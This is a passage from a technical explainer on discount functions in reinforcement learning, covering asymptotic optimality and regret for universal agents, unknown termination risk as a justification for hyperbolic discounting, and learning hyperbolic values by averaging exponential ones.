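| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | settles at 1/2 |

The average reward can converge only if runs of equal rewards become short compared with the agent's age. A horizon proportional to age then covers more and more runs, so the discounted value converges. As the runs lengthen, a fixed horizon eventually fits inside a single run, so the exponentially discounted value is close to 1 at the start of a long run of ones and close to 0 at the start of a long run of zeros. If each run is twice as long as the last, a horizon proportional to age covers only the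 next few runs, while the horizon of the weights 1/(n ln² n) covers an increasing number.

These theorems compare the discounted value and the average of the same rewards. They do not show that the policy with the highest discounted value also has the highest average. Suppose an agent must choose once between a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by nothing for ever, and nothing for ten steps followed by a reward of 1 for ever. With a gamma of 0.9, the options are worth 0.65 and 0.35, so the agent takes the first and its long-run average is 0. Both measures settle at 0 on that path, as Hutter's theorem requires. An agent with the weights 1/(n(n + 1)) would make the same mistake at age 1. At age 100 it would choose to wait, because the next ten steps hold only 9 per cent of its remaining weight.

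### How much exploration a horizon requires

An agent that doesn't know its environment must explore, and the discount sequence determines how long it must explore to learn what matters. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would act optimally on average in the long run. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI can stop exploring.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of why a Bayesian agent might never find the best action. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.95. Of a hundred others, one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With a gamma of 0.9, the small chance of gaining 0.05 per step doesn't justify the likely loss of 0.95 now. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward by pulling the safe lever forever, so it never finds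 the best one.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask whether any agent can do better across all deterministic computable environments. They consider the gap between the best possible normalised value and the agent's own, along the history the agent produces. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time shrinks to zero in every environment. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to zero.

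No deterministic policy is strongly optimal when the discount sequence is computable. No computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because an environment can run the agent's own program and reward only the actions the agent doesn't take. If we also allow deterministic policies that no program can compute, whether a weakly optimal policy exists depends on the discount sequence. One exists for exponential weights, but none exists for the weights 1/(n(n + 1)).

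The proof for the discount sequence 1/(n(n + 1)) uses two buttons. At each step, "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0.25. An agent that presses only "down" from some step t to step 2t may also receive a reward of 1 at every step afterwards. If this later reward exists, pursuing it from step t has a value of about 0.25 × ½ + 1 × ½ = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for always pressing "up", so the agent has reason to test for it.

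If there is no prize, each test has taken up half of the agent's life by the time it ends, and Lattimore and Hutter calculate that the average gap at that point is at least 1/64. An agent that keeps testing is therefore not weakly optimal in the environment without a prize. An agent that stops testing at step T is not weakly optimal in an environment that offers the prize only for a test begun after T, because it can't tell the two environments apart before such a test.

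An agent that discounts exponentially can limit the length of its tests. With a gamma of 0.99, pressing "down" for k steps to unlock the prize is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.99ᵏ, which exceeds 0.5 only if k is at most 109. The agent can ignore any prize that takes longer to unlock. If its 109-step tests become increasingly rare, it can repeat them forever while the fraction of time it spends testing approaches zero.

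Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal policy usually follows the best plan for the first environment on a list that is consistent with everything it has seen. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of random actions lasting log n steps. The bursts eventually exceed any fixed horizon, but they grow very slowly. With natural logarithms, a burst reaches 109 steps only after more than 10⁴⁷ steps. The theorem establishes that exponential discounting permits this kind of learning, but it doesn't show that the learning happens within a useful time.

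These results count against Hutter's case for power discounting. With a horizon proportional to the agent's age, the designer does not have to choose a time scale, but the agent also has a reason to care about possibilities that take a fixed fraction of its life to test.

### Thompson sampling and regret

Leike and colleagues obtain a guarantee for every summable discount sequence by using a different standard of success and an agent that randomises through Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one ε-effective horizon, then updates its beliefs and draws again. The value of ε shrinks towards zero over time.

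Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains why this works. Some of the environments the agent might draw have a best policy that is also good in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm. Others predict more reward than the agent can get. When the agent follows their best policies, the lower rewards it receives are evidence against them. The rest predict too little reward, and they become less credible when the agent follows a good policy and earns more than they predict.

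The expected gap to the best value therefore shrinks to zero in every environment in the class, including stochastic ones. As the agent ages, it becomes less likely to be making a serious mistake at any given time, though it may still make infinitely many. This is compatible with the two-button result because a randomising agent can keep running long tests even if it is unlikely to be in the middle of one at any particular age.

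A small gap in discounted value doesn't guarantee a high total reward. Leike and colleagues define regret over m steps as the highest expected undiscounted total reward that any policy could earn, minus the agent's own. If regret grows more slowly than m, the average loss per step shrinks to zero. They prove that Thompson sampling's regret grows this slowly under one condition on the discount sequence and one on the environment.

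The weights must be positive and decreasing, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. Power discounting does not meet the second condition. With the weights 1/(n(n + 1)) and ε at 5 per cent, an agent at age 1,000 follows each sampled policy for 19,000 steps, so if it samples a bad policy, it will have followed that policy for most of its life by the time it samples again. With the weights e^(−√n)/√n, an agent of the same age follows each sampled policy for only about 200 steps.

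The environment must also let the agent recover from its mistakes. If the agent acts as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the best policy, the difference between the value it can expect from then on and the value it could expect had it acted well all along must vanish as t grows. Whether this happens also depends on the discount sequence. Suppose that after any mistake the agent needs ten steps to walk back to a place where it receives a reward of 1 per step. With a gamma of 0.9, those ten steps hold 65 per cent of the remaining weight at every age, so the share of value lost never shrinks. With the weights e^(−√n)/√n, they hold about 5 per cent at age 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at age 1,000,000.

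The regret guarantee is therefore most useful for discount sequences between the exponential and the power function. Exponential weights meet the condition on the horizon, but they make recovery so hard that even ordinary finite-state environments, where the agent can always get from any state to any other, can fail the recoverability condition. Leike and colleagues offer e^(−√n)/√n as a sequence whose horizon grows, but slowly enough to meet the condition on the horizon.

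The same theorem applies to AIμ, which has nothing to learn. If the discount sequence and the environment meet the theorem's conditions, maximising discounted reward also keeps the undiscounted loss per step near zero. The agent that took ten rewards and then earned nothing shows what can happen when recovery is impossible.

None of these guarantees gives an agent a reason to avoid traps. Once an agent is in a state that it can't leave and where no action earns a reward, all its actions are equally good, so it counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, since one might contain a reward. They also see a conflict between discounting, which favours the present, and guarantees that apply only in the distant future.

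### A model-free universal agent

AIXI and the Thompson sampling agent both maintain models of the environment. Many practical reinforcement learning programs are model-free, so they learn which actions have high values without predicting what the environment will do. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments. Kim and Lee note that several earlier works had listed this as an open problem, including the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024).

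Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, uses its history to predict the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps after each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability τ it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with probability one, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays below any chosen ε. The proof assumes that AIQI's set of candidate predictors includes the correct one for its own behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter's result against strong optimality doesn't apply to AIQI because it randomises. But since AIQI never stops taking random actions, the theorem guarantees only that the gap becomes small, not that it reaches zero.

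The main proof uses exponential discounting, and its settings depend heavily on gamma. For an ε of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.99, the theorem requires predictions over 917 steps and at most one random action in 10,000. With a gamma of 0.999, it requires predictions over about 11,500 steps and at most one random action in 100,000. Random actions can do more damage over a longer horizon, so the agent must take fewer of them.

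Kim and Lee extend the result to other discount sequences if the ratio w(n + 1)/w(n) eventually stays below some number smaller than 1. The weights must then shrink at least as fast as an exponential function, which keeps the horizon bounded, so one H and one τ work at every age. This excludes power discounting because the ratio approaches 1. For the weights 1/(n(n + 1)), it is n/(n + 2), which is 0.98 at step 100 and 0.998 at step 1,000. The condition also excludes the weights e^(−√n)/√n for the same reason, along with every other sequence whose horizon grows without limit.

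### Leaving time preference to the environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid choosing a discount sequence by leaving rewards undiscounted. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define an agent's intelligence as the sum of its expected total rewards in all computable environments, each multiplied by the simplicity weight 2⁻ᴷ. To keep the totals finite, they admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds a fixed limit, which *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) gives as 1.

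Any preference about time is then part of the environment. If a task is urgent, the environment gives a smaller reward for finishing it late. If waiting is risky, the environment sometimes withdraws the reward. Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant because an environment can represent far more complex preferences about time than a list of weights can. For example, it can make one task urgent but not another.

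They also note that without a discount function, the designer loses a direct way to make the agent more or less short-sighted and has to change the rewards instead. The limit on total reward also excludes even simple environments, such as one that gives a reward of 1 at every step, unless their rewards are first rescaled. *Universal Intelligence* mentions geometric and harmonic discounting as ways to rescale them, which brings a discount function back as part of the environment. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also leaves discounting to the environment, and it has to restrict itself to environments where every agent's total reward is well defined.

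If total reward is bounded, a given agent's performance can be measured, but a best policy may not exist. The environment whose single reward grows from 1/2 towards 1 meets Legg and Hutter's limit, because its total reward never exceeds 1. An undiscounted agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. To guarantee a best policy, the designer also needs Lattimore and Hutter's assumption that very distant rewards add almost nothing, which excludes this environment.

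## Unknown risk of termination as a reason for hyperbolic discounting

An agent that might not survive to collect a later reward has a reason to prefer an earlier one, even if its designer gives it no discount function. When the risk is constant, the agent makes the same choices as an exponential discounter if it knows the risk, but its choices can match hyperbolic discounting if it doesn't. This is a common argument that hyperbolic preferences can be rational. What the agent learns by surviving determines whether abandoning a plan can also be rational.

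### A constant, known risk

The discount factor γ can be interpreted as the agent's probability of surviving each step. Fedus and colleagues prove that if a task ends with probability 1 − γ after each step and the agent doesn't discount, every policy has the same Q-value for each state and action as in the original task with exponential discounting.

For example, suppose the manager with the ageing bus engine doesn't discount, but the depot has a 10 per cent chance of closing after each period. The two engine states are still worth 5.34 and 4.31, as they were with a gamma of 0.9. The depot stays open for ten periods on average, counting the present one, so the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ) is an expected lifetime here.

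Only the expected totals are equal. The second manager's actual total depends on when the depot closes, and a manager who disliked that uncertainty would value the two situations differently. The argument therefore holds only for an agent that cares just about the average total. The designer should also avoid counting the same risk twice. If a training environment already has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step, and the designer adds a gamma of 0.95 to represent that risk, the agent acts as if the chance were almost 10 per cent.

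In continuous time, with a constant hazard rate λ, the chance of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt), so gamma equals e^(−λ). A gamma of 0.9 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.105. The risk can also be to the reward rather than the agent. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender, who should demand an interest rate that matches the borrower's risk of default.

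### A constant but unknown risk

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in either of two environments. In one it survives each step with probability 0.99, and in the other with probability 0.5. Its chance of surviving the first step is the average, 0.745. But if it survives ten steps, it is almost certainly in the safer environment, and its chance of surviving the eleventh is 0.989. The combined survival curve falls steeply at first and then gently, and no single gamma can reproduce that shape.

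Peter Sozou extended this reasoning to a continuous range of hazard rates in 1998. As Fedus and colleagues recount, he gave each rate λ the prior density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), an exponential distribution in which low rates are more likely than high ones and the mean is k. The agent's overall chance of surviving until t is the average of e^(−λt) over this distribution:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

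This is the hyperbolic discount function, and its parameter k is the mean hazard rate. With k = 0.5, a reward ten steps away has a weight of 1/6. If the agent knew the hazard rate was exactly 0.5, the weight would be only 0.007. The uncertainty gives distant rewards more weight because the hazard rate might be very low.

Other beliefs about the hazard rate lead to other discount functions. A Gamma distribution with shape α and rate β has mean α/β and gives

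S(t) = 1/(1 + t/β)^α.

Sozou's case has α = 1 and β = 1/k. If α and β increase in proportion, the mean hazard rate stays the same but the belief becomes more precise. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) recovers exponential discounting as the limit. If every hazard rate from 0 to k is equally likely, the discount function is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). The table compares four beliefs with the same mean hazard rate of 0.5.

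| Belief about the hazard rate | Discount function | Weight at t = 1 | Weight at t = 10 | Weight at t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.5 | e^(−0.5t) | 0.61 | 0.007 | almost 0 |
| Gamma with shape 2 | 1/(1 + 0.25t)² | 0.64 | 0.082 | 0.0015 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | (1 − e^(−t))/t | 0.63 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Exponential | 1/(1 + 0.5t) | 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.020 |

The four discount functions are similar after one step but differ greatly after a hundred. An agent is likely to survive a hundred steps only if its hazard rate is close to zero, so the weight at that point depends mainly on how much probability the prior gives to such rates. The exponential prior has twice the density of the uniform prior at zero, so its weight at t = 100 is about twice as large.

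### When the value is finite

If an agent earns a reward of 1 per unit of time until it terminates, its undiscounted value is its expected lifetime, which is the area under S(t). With Sozou's exponential prior, this area is infinite. If k is 0.5, for example, the agent has a 50% chance of terminating within two time units, but its expected lifetime is still infinite because the prior puts enough probability on hazard rates near zero.

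*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that the value of bounded rewards over an infinite horizon is finite if the exponent α is greater than 1. If α is 1 or less, the value is infinite whenever the rewards stay above some positive level. When α is greater than 1, the expected lifetime is β/(α − 1), which is 4 for the Gamma belief in the table.

Lattimore and Hutter's suggestion of raising the hyperbola's denominator to a power slightly above 1 corresponds to a Gamma belief about the hazard rate, with a density that falls to zero as the rate approaches zero. Fedus and colleagues keep the exponent at 1, but the problem doesn't arise because they consider only tasks that end. It also doesn't arise when the agent chooses between single rewards, such as 10 points and 15 points.

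### What an agent learns by surviving

Suppose the agent with k = 0.5 is ten steps away from the 10 points and plans to wait for the 15 points three steps later. Surviving those ten steps makes high hazard rates less plausible. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each rate λ by e^(−λt), the chance of surviving for a time t at that rate. The posterior is another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(1/k + t). After ten steps, the mean hazard rate has fallen from 1/2 to 1/12.

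The agent should therefore discount with k = 1/12 from this point, which gives the 15 points a weight of 1/(1 + 3/12) = 0.8. We get the same weight by dividing the chance of surviving 13 steps by the chance of surviving 10: (1/7.5)/(1/6) = 0.8. The 15 points are now worth 15 × 0.8 = 12, so the agent waits as planned.

| When the agent compares the rewards | Value of the 10 points | Value of the 15 points | Agent prefers |
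|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps before the 10 points | 1.67 | 2.00 | 15 points |
| At the 10 points, with updated weights | 10.00 | 12.00 | 15 points |
| At the 10 points, with weights that start afresh | 10.00 | 6.00 | 10 points |

In the last row, the agent still uses a mean hazard rate of 1/2, as if surviving ten steps had taught it nothing.

Each time the agent survives a step, updating its belief about the hazard increases 1/k by 1, which is the condition for a hyperbolic agent to stay consistent. Whatever the agent believed about the hazard at the start, surviving until now changes a later reward's weight from S(later) to S(later)/S(now). This multiplies every remaining weight by the same factor, 1/S(now), so the weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The unknown-risk argument therefore supports hyperbolic discounting with a fixed origin.

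*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) models an agent that discounts for delay itself as well as for risk. An agent that updates its beliefs about the risk by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans if and only if its discounting for delay is exponential, whatever pattern the risk follows.

Halevy also describes a simple case that can produce the quasi-hyperbolic function, in which some promises are worthless and the rest are always kept. Suppose that 40 per cent of promises are worthless and that the agent also discounts by 0.95 per step. A promised reward t steps away has a weight of 0.6 × 0.95ᵗ, while an immediate reward has a weight of 1. If one promise covers both the 10 points and the 15 points, the arrival of the 10 points shows that the promise is good. The 15 points are then worth 15 × 0.95³ = 12.9, and the agent waits. An agent that ignored this evidence would apply the factor of 0.6 again,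 value the 15 points at 7.7 and take the 10.

Averaging over unknown discount rates gives the same hyperbolic curve as averaging over unknown hazard rates, but Halevy notes that averaging over discount rates leads to inconsistent choices. An agent that survives has evidence that its hazard rate is low, but the passing of time alone gives it no evidence about which discount rate is right, so it applies the same average at every step.

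An agent may act more patiently the longer it survives. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* simulates an agent that first moves towards a small nearby reward and later, once the risk seems lower, crosses to a larger distant one. The paper calls this a preference reversal, but the agent does not break its plan, because its best policy depends on time and includes the switch from the start.

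### When the risk is redrawn

Returning to the original belief about the risk of termination makes sense if past survival gives no information about future risk. In Fedus and colleagues' model, the environment draws a new hazard rate at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. The agent should therefore return to its original belief when a new episode begins, but update that belief as it survives within an episode. The learning method they build on this model uses the same hyperbolic weights at every step, so it does not update the belief.

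An agent that expects the environment to redraw the hazard rate during a task has no reason to break its plan. Suppose the agent with k = 0.5 knows that a redraw will happen just as the 10 points become available. From the start, it gives the 10 points a weight of 1/6 and the 15 points a weight of 1/6 × 0.4 = 1/15, so they are worth 1.67 and 1.00. It plans to take the 10 points and does so. If the environment redraws the rate at every step, the agent's chance of surviving each step is always 2/3, and its weights are exponential. If a redraw comes as a surprise, the agent may change course, but it does so because of new information.

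### Rewards that may arrive early

The economists Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) argue in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's model cannot explain why people change their minds. In February, most people would rather do a seven-hour tax return on April 1 than an eight-hour one on April 15, but as April 1 approaches they want to postpone it. They say Sozou's model predicts the opposite. Under this model, the longer the task remains, the lower people estimate the hazard rate to be, so they should become more determined not to postpone it.

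This slightly overstates the effect, because updating doesn't change the relative value of two options. In the points example, the 15 points are worth 1.2 times as much as the 10 points both before and after the ten steps. But Dasgupta and Maskin are right that the model doesn't produce the change of mind.

Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation is that rewards arrive at uncertain times. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but usually ripen later, and either fruit might ripen early. There is also a constant, known risk that crows will eat the fruit first. The chance of early ripening makes the blackberries attractive at first. As time passes and they stay unripe, this chance shrinks, and the loss is greater for the more valuable fruit. They prove that if the bird is ever indifferent between the two, it prefers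 the blackberries before that moment and the raspberries afterwards.

We can apply their formula to the 10 and 15 points. Suppose these rewards are due at steps 10 and 13, and the known hazard rate is 0.2. Suppose also that, as judged from the start, each reward has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any given step before it is due. At the start, the 15 points are worth 3.86 and the 10 points 2.84, so the agent prefers the 15. If neither reward has arrived by step 10, the 15 points are worth 9.15, so the agent prefers the 10. Its preference changes at about step 8.5. Without the chance of early arrival, it would have preferred the 10 points throughout.

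In this example, the agent gains by switching and could have planned to do so from the start. It switches because the reward has not come early, so this is not a plan reversal. The result also depends on the distribution of arrival times and can fail if, for example, only the smaller reward can come early.

Dasgupta and Maskin attribute true plan reversals to instincts that evolved for uncertain rewards but now operate where the timing is fixed. In the experiments they discuss, pigeons chose between a small early meal and a larger late one, and could later change their choice. Many that chose the larger meal switched to the smaller one, even though the meals came at fixed times. The pigeons that had switched often were the most likely to learn to use a third key that removed the chance to switch. This account explains how plan reversals might arise, but it gives a designer no reason to build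 them into an agent whose rewards arrive on schedule.

It is also unclear how often people become less patient as a reward approaches. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (2012) asked people on more than one date to choose between an earlier and a later reward, and found that shifts towards the earlier reward were as common as shifts towards the later one.

### Whether real risks fit the argument

Human mortality fits this explanation poorly. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in people and animals. The risk of death also rises with age after childhood, while hyperbolic discounting requires an expected hazard that falls with delay.

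Halevy shows that learning about one's own frailty can outweigh ageing. With an exponential prior, this happens only if the expected hazard rate at the start is greater than the rate at which ageing increases the hazard. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model of retirement, the part of the hazard due to ageing grows by about 9 per cent a year, so a person would have to start with an expected hazard above 9 per cent a year. The model's hazard at age 65 is only about 0.7 per cent. The argument for hyperbolic discounting fits the risk of a broken promise better, because a promise that people have kept for a long time is more likely to be reliable.

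For artificial agents, Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help only if the hazard rate is uncertain and the agent must choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. If the designer knows the hazard rate, a single gamma is best. They also point out that the hazard may change over time, or depend on the agent's policy as well as on the environment.

A discount function cannot represent risks that depend on what the agent does. Suppose a robot can reach a reward in three steps along a ledge, with a 20 per cent chance of falling at each step, or in ten steps along a corridor, with a 2 per cent chance of breaking down at each step. It has a 51 per cent chance of reaching the reward along the ledge and an 82 per cent chance along the corridor. Any discount function that decreases with delay gives the ledge a higher value because it is shorter. The robot also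 learns little about the ledge's risk from surviving the corridor. It needs a separate estimate of the chance of termination for each state and action.

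## Learning hyperbolic values from many exponential ones

The usual Bellman update relies on a constant discount factor, so it can't learn hyperbolic values directly. Fedus and colleagues instead learn exponential values for several discount factors at once and take a weighted average of them.

### Why a one-step update fails

Replacing gamma in the Bellman update with the hyperbolic weight for one step, 1/(1 + k), still produces exponential discounting, because the same factor compounds at every step. With k = 0.5, the agent discounts exponentially with a gamma of 2/3. It gives a reward ten steps away a weight of (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.017, while the hyperbolic function gives it 1/6 ≈ 0.167.

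*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) shows that the form of discounting depends on how the designer divides a wait into states. If the agent spends a ten-step wait in one state, a single update can apply the weight 1/(1 + 10k), which makes the discounting hyperbolic. If the designer divides the same wait into ten one-step states, the discounting is exponential.

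William Alexander and Joshua Brown proposed a way to keep a one-step update in 2010. Their rule, as Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014) restate it in *Discounting of reward sequences*, is

V(s) = (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)/r̄)

where r̄ is the total reward that the agent expects in the trial. The rule uses the next state's value to work out how far away the reward is. Suppose the only reward is 10 points and k is 0.5. One step before the reward, the value is 10/1.5 = 6.67, and two steps before it, 6.67/1.33 = 5. These are the correct hyperbolic values. A value of 5 can only mean that the 10 points are two steps away.

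With several rewards, the value no longer determines the delays, and the rule departs from hyperbolic discounting. For 10 points now and 10 more in ten steps, the rule gives 12.14, while the two hyperbolic values add up to 11.67. Zarr and colleagues tested which describes people better. They asked 25 people to choose between an immediate sum and three hypothetical payments of $1,000, varying the delay before the first payment and the gaps between payments. The answers were noisy, but a model that discounts each payment separately and adds up the results generally fitted them better than Alexander and Brown's rule.

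### The integral identity

A weighted average of exponential functions can be exactly hyperbolic:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

To check this, we can integrate γ^(1/k + t − 1) from 0 to 1, which gives 1/(1/k + t), and divide by k. This is the same average as in the unknown-risk argument, with each hazard rate λ rewritten as γ = e^(−λ).

When k is 1, every gamma has the same weight. A smaller k moves the weight towards gammas near 1. With k = 0.05, 88 per cent of the weight is on gammas above 0.9.

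The identity extends from single rewards to values because a value is a sum of discounted rewards. If the agent follows a fixed policy π, and the sums are finite, we can average over gamma after adding up the rewards instead of before:

Q_hyperbolic(s, a) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) Q_γ(s, a) dγ

Here Q_γ is the ordinary exponential value of the policy π. The agent can learn each Q_γ with its own Bellman update, and it needs the hyperbolic weights only when it combines the results.

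We can check this with the rewards 4, 6 and 8, whose exponential value is 4 + 6γ + 8γ². With k = 0.5, the weight w(γ) is 2γ, and the weighted average is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, which equals the hyperbolic return. One step later, the exponential value of the remaining rewards is 6 + 8γ, and the same weights give 11.33, which is also the hyperbolic return from that step.

All the exponential values must describe the same policy. Suppose an agent can choose between 10 points now and 15 points in three steps. Taking the 10 points is best for gammas below about 0.874, and waiting, which is worth 15γ³, is best for higher gammas. Averaging these best values with k = 0.5 gives 10.58. But the hyperbolic value is 10 for taking the 10 points and 6 for waiting, so neither choice is worth 10.58. The average is too high because it combines the value of taking the 10 points under some gammas with the value of waiting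 under others. Q-learning, the standard method for learning the value of the best policy, can cause this error if each gamma's update uses its own best action at the next step.

### Micro-agents that vote

Kurth-Nelson and Redish built an agent from many "micro-agents", each with its own table of values and its own gamma, chosen at random between 0 and 1. The micro-agents vote on each action according to their learned values. Since the gammas are spread evenly, the whole agent should, by the identity, discount hyperbolically with k = 1.

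They tested this with the adjusting-delay procedure, which the psychologist James Mazur developed for animals. The agent chooses between two levers that deliver rewards of different sizes after different delays. The experimenter fixes one delay and adjusts the other until the agent chooses both levers equally often. Repeating this for a range of fixed delays gives a line that shows the discount function.

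For an exponential discounter, the two delays always differ by the same amount, so the line has a slope of 1. For a hyperbolic discounter choosing between 10 and 15 points, the delays D₁₀ and D₁₅ that make the rewards equally attractive satisfy

D₁₅ = 1.5 D₁₀ + 0.5/k

The slope is the ratio of the two rewards. With k = 0.5, for example, 10 points in four steps are worth as much as 15 points in seven. In Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulations, the slope matched the ratio of the rewards and the intercept was close to the hyperbolic prediction. The results were similar but noisier with as few as ten micro-agents.

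They also compared four designs on a single long state and on an equivalent chain of ten short ones.

| Design | One long state | Chain of ten states |
|---|---|---|
| One exponential update | exponential | exponential |
| One hyperbolic update | hyperbolic | exponential |
| Many gammas, shared value table | hyperbolic | exponential |
| Many gammas, separate value tables | hyperbolic | hyperbolic |

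A shared table averages the micro-agents' different gammas at every step. Gammas spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5, so each step of the chain halves the value. With separate tables, each micro-agent compounds its own gamma along the whole chain before the values are averaged.

Changing the distribution of gamma changes the discount function. The agent discounted more slowly when Kurth-Nelson and Redish included more high gammas and faster when they included more low ones. A mixture of mostly very high and very low gammas did not produce a hyperbola.

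### Which discount functions can be built this way

Felix Hausdorff proved in 1921 that a sequence of discount weights is an average of exponentials, with non-negative averaging weights and gammas between 0 and 1, exactly when it is completely monotone. This means that the discount weights are never negative and never increase with delay. The drops between neighbouring discount weights also never increase, nor do the differences between neighbouring drops, and so on for all further differences.

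The first four hyperbolic weights for k = 0.5 are 1, 0.667, 0.5 and 0.4. They drop by 0.333, 0.167 and 0.1, and the drops themselves shrink by 0.167 and 0.067. If we keep taking differences this way, they stay positive at every level.

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting is also a weighted average of exponential discounts, and it needs only two gammas. Its discount factors 1, βδ, βδ², … come from giving weight 1 − β to a gamma of 0 and weight β to a gamma of δ. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.95, the value is 0.4 times the expected immediate reward plus 0.6 times the exponential value for a gamma of 0.95.

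A sharp cut-off cannot be written as an average of exponentials. An agent that looks three steps ahead has the weights 1, 1, 1, 0, and the drops between them, 0, 0, 1, increase. Also, a reward one step away has a weight of 1 only if the gammas average 1. Since no gamma exceeds 1, all the weight must then be on a gamma of exactly 1, which never discounts anything. A function that declines proportionally faster at longer delays, as survival does under a rising risk of death, cannot be written this way either. In any average of exponentials, the high gammas make up a growing share of what remains, so the proportional decline cannot speed up.

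Fedus and colleagues' theorem also allows negative weights, which can match any finite list of discount weights. For example, multiplying the values for gammas of 0, 0.5 and 1 by −2, 4 and −1 gives discount weights of 1, 1 and 0 for the first three rewards. But the fourth reward gets a weight of −0.5, and errors in the learned values can grow. If each learned value is wrong by up to 0.1, the combined value can be wrong by 0.7, compared with at most 0.1 when the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. To ignore rewards after a cut-off, it is simpler to learn a separate value for each number of steps remaining, because the value with three steps left is the next reward plus the value with two steps left.

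### From the integral to a network

No agent can learn values for infinitely many gammas, so Fedus and colleagues choose a finite grid. They first set the largest gamma below 1, because learning can become unstable as gamma approaches 1. They then space the other gammas more closely near the top of the range. When k is 1, the gap between gamma and 1 shrinks by the same proportion from each gamma to the next. Ten intervals with a largest gamma of 0.99 give roughly 0, 0.37, 0.60, 0.75, 0.84, 0.90, 0.94, 0.96, 0.975, 0.984 and 0.99.

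They replace the integral with a Riemann sum, which approximates the area under a curve by a row of rectangles:

Q_hyperbolic(s, a) ≈ Σᵢ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) w(γᵢ) Q_γᵢ(s, a)

Each rectangle is as wide as the gap to the next gamma, and its height comes from the lower gamma. Since values usually rise with gamma, the sum tends to be too low. On the grid above, a reward ten steps away gets a weight of 0.063 instead of 0.091. Averaging the heights at the two ends of each interval would give 0.085. Fedus and colleagues chose the lower sum for simplicity and mention that better estimates exist.

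A single neural network learns the Q-values for every gamma. Most of the network is shared and turns the state into a list of features. A small output layer for each gamma turns these features into Q-values, so an extra gamma adds little computation. All the output layers learn from the same experience, but each uses its own gamma in the update.

Stopping the integral at a largest gamma, γ_max, also introduces an error. Even with infinitely many gammas below γ_max, the discount function would be

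γ_max^(1/k + t) / (1 + kt)

Capping the discount factor multiplies the hyperbola by an exponential, so distant rewards lose the largest share of their weight. With k = 0.05, a reward 16 steps away loses 30 per cent of its weight if the maximum discount factor is 0.99, and 4 per cent if it is 0.999.

### The Pathworld test

Fedus and colleagues tested the accuracy of these values in Pathworld, where the agent's only decision is which of several paths to follow to the end. Path i has i² steps and a reward of i at the end, so longer paths give larger rewards but less reward per step.

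They trained the agent with hyperbolic discounting and no risk of dying, then compared its values with the undiscounted rewards it could expect if it might die on the way. Each episode had a hidden, constant hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05, so path i is worth i/(1 + 0.05i²) on average. The table compares these averages with the values for three single gammas.

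| Path | Steps | True value | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.975 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 1.76 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 0.57 | 2.02 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 3.66 |

With a gamma of 0.975, the agent chooses path 4, one of the best. But if only paths 1 and 10 were available, it would take path 1, although path 10 is worth much more. A gamma fitted to one decision can therefore lead to a poor choice in another.

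The hyperbolic agent's values had a mean squared error of 0.002 across the paths, compared with 0.566 to 2.809 for five single gammas. The hyperbolic agent's accuracy depended heavily on its largest gamma. Lowering that gamma from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error to 0.233, and lowering it to 0.9 raised the error to 2.281, about as high as for most of the single gammas.

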